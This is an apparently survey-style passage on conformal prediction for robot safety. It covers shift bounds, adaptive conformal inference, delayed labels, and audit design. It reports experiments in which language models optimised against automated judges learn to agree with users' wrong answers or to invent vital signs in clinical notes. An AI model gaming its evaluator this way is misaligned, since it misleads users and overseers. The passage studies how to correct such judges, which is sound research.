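*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a constraint learned from human labels. A person watches a drone's simulated flights and stops each one that becomes unsafe. In the simplest version of the method, an alarm goes off whenever the drone comes within a distance $r$ of a state where the person stopped a flight. Feldman and colleagues choose $r$ so that the alarm misses, on average, at most a share $\epsilon$ of future unsafe flights. They do this with full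 conformal prediction, a variant that needs no held-out data. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is $1/26$, or 3.8%.

The guarantee weakens when the unsafe states in deployment differ from the recorded ones. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states. Then

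$$P(\text{missed unsafe state})\;\le\;\epsilon+\frac{N}{N+1}\big(2d-d^2\big).$$

With a large calibration set, $\epsilon=5\%$ and $d=0.1$, the bound becomes $0.05+0.20-0.01=24\%$. A shift that moves a tenth of the probability can therefore raise the guaranteed limit on the miss rate from 5% to 24%.

The actual miss rate can be much lower than the bound. In one test, Feldman and colleagues varied how often the drone started in each half of a room, which affected the pillars it hit. When a quarter of the recorded collisions came from the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% at every new mix of starting positions, although the bound would have allowed about 47% at an even mix. When the recordings contained no collisions from the upper half, the miss rate rose steeply as those collisions became more common, and it came fairly close to the bound. Including every kind of failure in the recordings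 therefore matters more than including them in the right proportions.

Developers usually cannot calculate $d$ in advance, because it compares unsafe states, and identifying unsafe states in deployment requires labels. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) lists versions of conformal prediction for covariate shift and label-prior shift, but these methods also require the right weights.

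Acting on the alarm can itself cause a shift. With its original planner, which had no information about where the obstacles were, the drone collided in 52% of flights. When Feldman and colleagues made the planner avoid states that would set off the alarm, the drone still collided in 32% of 50 test flights, mostly near the obstacles' corners. The planner had steered it towards places the alarm did not cover. They reduced the rate to 14% by keeping the original planner and switching to a route based on recorded safe flights only when the original plan set off the alarm. The drone then behaved as it had in the recordings until the alarm went off.

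### Adjusting the bound after each error

Gibbs and Candès introduced a method for unknown and continuing shifts in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It changes the bound after every prediction. Let $\alpha$ be the target share of misses, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the error at step $t$ exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. The method sets each bound using a working level $\alpha_t$, which it updates by

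$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a wider bound. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$, a miss lowers the working level from 0.20 to 0.16, while a step without a miss raises it to 0.21.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\text{err}_t)=\frac{\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1}{\eta} .$$

The right side cannot grow without limit. Once $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the bound is infinite and misses stop, and once it rises above 1, every step counts as a miss. If the working level starts at $\alpha$, it follows that

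$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

Cao and Bansal used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$ on their robot arm, which makes the right side $17/T$. The share of misses is therefore guaranteed to be within 1.7 percentage points of 20% after 1,000 steps, or about a minute at that robot's speed, but only within 17 points after 100 steps.

This result assumes nothing about the data, so it holds even on a wet floor that the sensors cannot detect. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it applies only to the average over the sequence. If it allows 200 misses in 1,000 steps, all 200 could occur in the wet aisle. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, therefore also report results for the worst stretch of 100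 or 250 steps.

The update requires checking after every step whether the error exceeded the bound. A robot can check this by comparing its predicted and measured positions, which is how Cao and Bansal's filter reacted to a slippery patch. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses similar feedback when friction or gravity changes. Its method infers the new dynamics from the robot's recent movements and adds a conformal margin when checking whether the predicted next state is safe. In simulation, it had fewer violations than the baseline methods.

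Prediction errors are different from violations, though. To control violations directly, developers would have to set $\text{err}_t=1$ when a violation happens, and the method would then correct itself only after harm had occurred.

The update is also erratic when violations are rare. Suppose the target is one collision in 1,000 manoeuvres and $\eta=0.05$. A single collision lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.001 to about −0.049, and each safe manoeuvre raises it by only 0.00005. The bound is then infinite for the next 980 or so steps, so a filter that relied on it would block every manoeuvre, and the robot would meet its target by standing still. A step size of 0.001 would avoid this, but the robot would then need a million manoeuvres before its collision rate was guaranteed to be within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

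### Late and missing labels

Violation labels often arrive late. A person may review a robot's video the next day, and a chatbot's harmful answer may be discovered only when someone complains. El Halabi and Brandt analyse labels that arrive $\tau$ steps after the prediction. The update then splits into $\tau$ separate sequences, each updated only once every $\tau$ steps, and the bound on the long-run error becomes $\tau$ times as large. With the same settings as before and labels 40 steps late, the bound after 1,000 steps is 68 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. It takes 40,000 steps to bring it back down to 1.7 points.

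A delay in receiving labels does more harm when conditions change quickly. For example, if a floor dries within an hour, labels that arrive the next day are too late to help on that floor. El Halabi and Brandt use the ratio of the delay to the time over which past errors remain informative. In simulations where each error resembled the previous one, this ratio explained the width and accuracy of the intervals well. It explained them less well when only the size of the errors persisted, or when conditions switched abruptly between states.

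Some labels never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that lose some feedback because they cannot track every prediction until its outcome is known. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a case where the system sees the true label only if its prediction set contains it.

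Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume that the system's decisions never get labels. At random moments, their method requests the true label instead of making a prediction. Because the requests are random, the labelled cases give an unbiased estimate of how every threshold would have performed, including those the system never used.

One test of the method used a classifier that sorted chatbot prompts into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. The method queried labels for about 5% of prompts. To contain the right category equally often, its prediction sets had to be slightly larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, which received every label.

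The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the 6,404 rewritten prompts and 32 possible thresholds, it allows the expected share of correct sets to fall 25 percentage points below the nominal level. For a million prompts with 1% labeled, it would allow a shortfall of just under 5 points.

### Choosing labels before optimising a policy

Random labels of a policy's current behaviour can miss the cases that matter most once developers optimise the policy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study this for language models trained against an automated judge. Developers label a few outputs, use the labels to correct the judge, and then optimise the model against the corrected judge. If $\pi$ is the original model and $f$ the judge's score, ideal optimisation of strength $\beta$ gives

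$$\pi_f(x)\propto\pi(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)} .$$

Suppose the original model gives a bad answer 3% of the time, and the judge scores it one point above the good answer. Optimisation at $\beta=4$ raises the bad answer's probability to 63%, yet 20 labelled samples from the original model would more likely than not contain no bad answers.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising against the corrected judge is at most

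$$\frac{\beta}{2}\times C\times V .$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs that developers label. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio of an output's probability after optimisation to its probability of being chosen for labelling. The maximum is taken over outputs and over a range of policies between the one optimised against the corrected judge and the one optimised against the truth. The overlap condition matters here too, because $C$ is infinite if optimisation can lead to outputs that developers would never label.

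Envelope sampling minimises the worst possible $C$. For each output, it finds the highest probability that a model could give that output after being optimised against any plausible score, then draws outputs for labelling in proportion to these probabilities. A score counts as plausible if it is close to the current judge's. In practice, developers can first optimise a model against the uncorrected judge, then sample from that model with extra weight on its rarer outputs.

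In one experiment, the user stated a wrong answer to each trivia question, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could choose only between the right answer and the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation against the original judge and 37.7% of the time after. With 256 labels on the original model's own answers, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, but with 256 labels from envelope sampling it was 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with the original model.

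In another experiment, a model wrote clinical notes and a judge scored them for completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge using only eight labelled notes. The original model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of its notes. After optimisation, the rate was 19.8% when the eight labelled notes came from the original model and 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. A stronger language model, not physicians, supplied the labels, so the result depends on how accurate those labels are. The theory also assumes that the judge's scores are already fairly close to the true ones, which developers usually cannot check.

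Robot developers could do something similar by optimising the route planner against the current collision model in simulation. They would then run low-speed tests of the manoeuvres that the optimised planner selects, before using it in the warehouse.

### Random audits and disagreement audits

After deployment, developers who spend a limited labelling budget only on cases where the ensemble disagrees can miss most violations. Suppose a violation means passing too close to a worker, which only a person reviewing the video can judge. Of 10,000 manoeuvres, the ensemble's members disagree strongly on 500, and 20% of these are violations. On the other 9,500, they all predict a risk of 0.2%, but the true rate is 2%. The overall violation rate is therefore 2.9%, and about two thirds of the violations are among the manoeuvres on which the members agree.

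With 500 labels, developers could expect the following results.

| Audit | Violations found | Of these, in cases where members agree | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 high-disagreement cases | 100 | 0 | 1.2%, if they trust the model on the rest |
| 500 random cases | 14 or 15 | 9 or 10 | 2.9% ± 1.5 points |
| 250 random cases from each group | 55 | 5 | 2.9% ± 1.7 points |

The disagreement audit finds the most violations but gives the most misleading estimate of the violation rate, because it never samples the cases where all the members are wrong together. Labelling more cases chosen by disagreement would not correct this. The split audit finds almost four times as many violations as the fully random one and estimates the rate nearly as well. For that estimate, developers must weight each group by its share of all manoeuvres, which works only if every manoeuvre had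 a known, non-zero chance of selection.

A disagreement audit can still be better for collecting violations for retraining, although Gleave and Irving found no such benefit for their reward models. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing cases adaptively cannot improve on a fixed random rate in the worst case, but it may help when errors follow a pattern. Developers can raise the random rate for a while after a drift alarm, as long as they keep it above zero at other times.

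Even a random audit of completed manoeuvres leaves out those the safety filter blocked. Developers can run a random sample of the blocked manoeuvres on a closed track, with foam obstacles in place of shelves and people. Without such tests, they cannot tell whether the filter prevents collisions or mostly stops safe manoeuvres.
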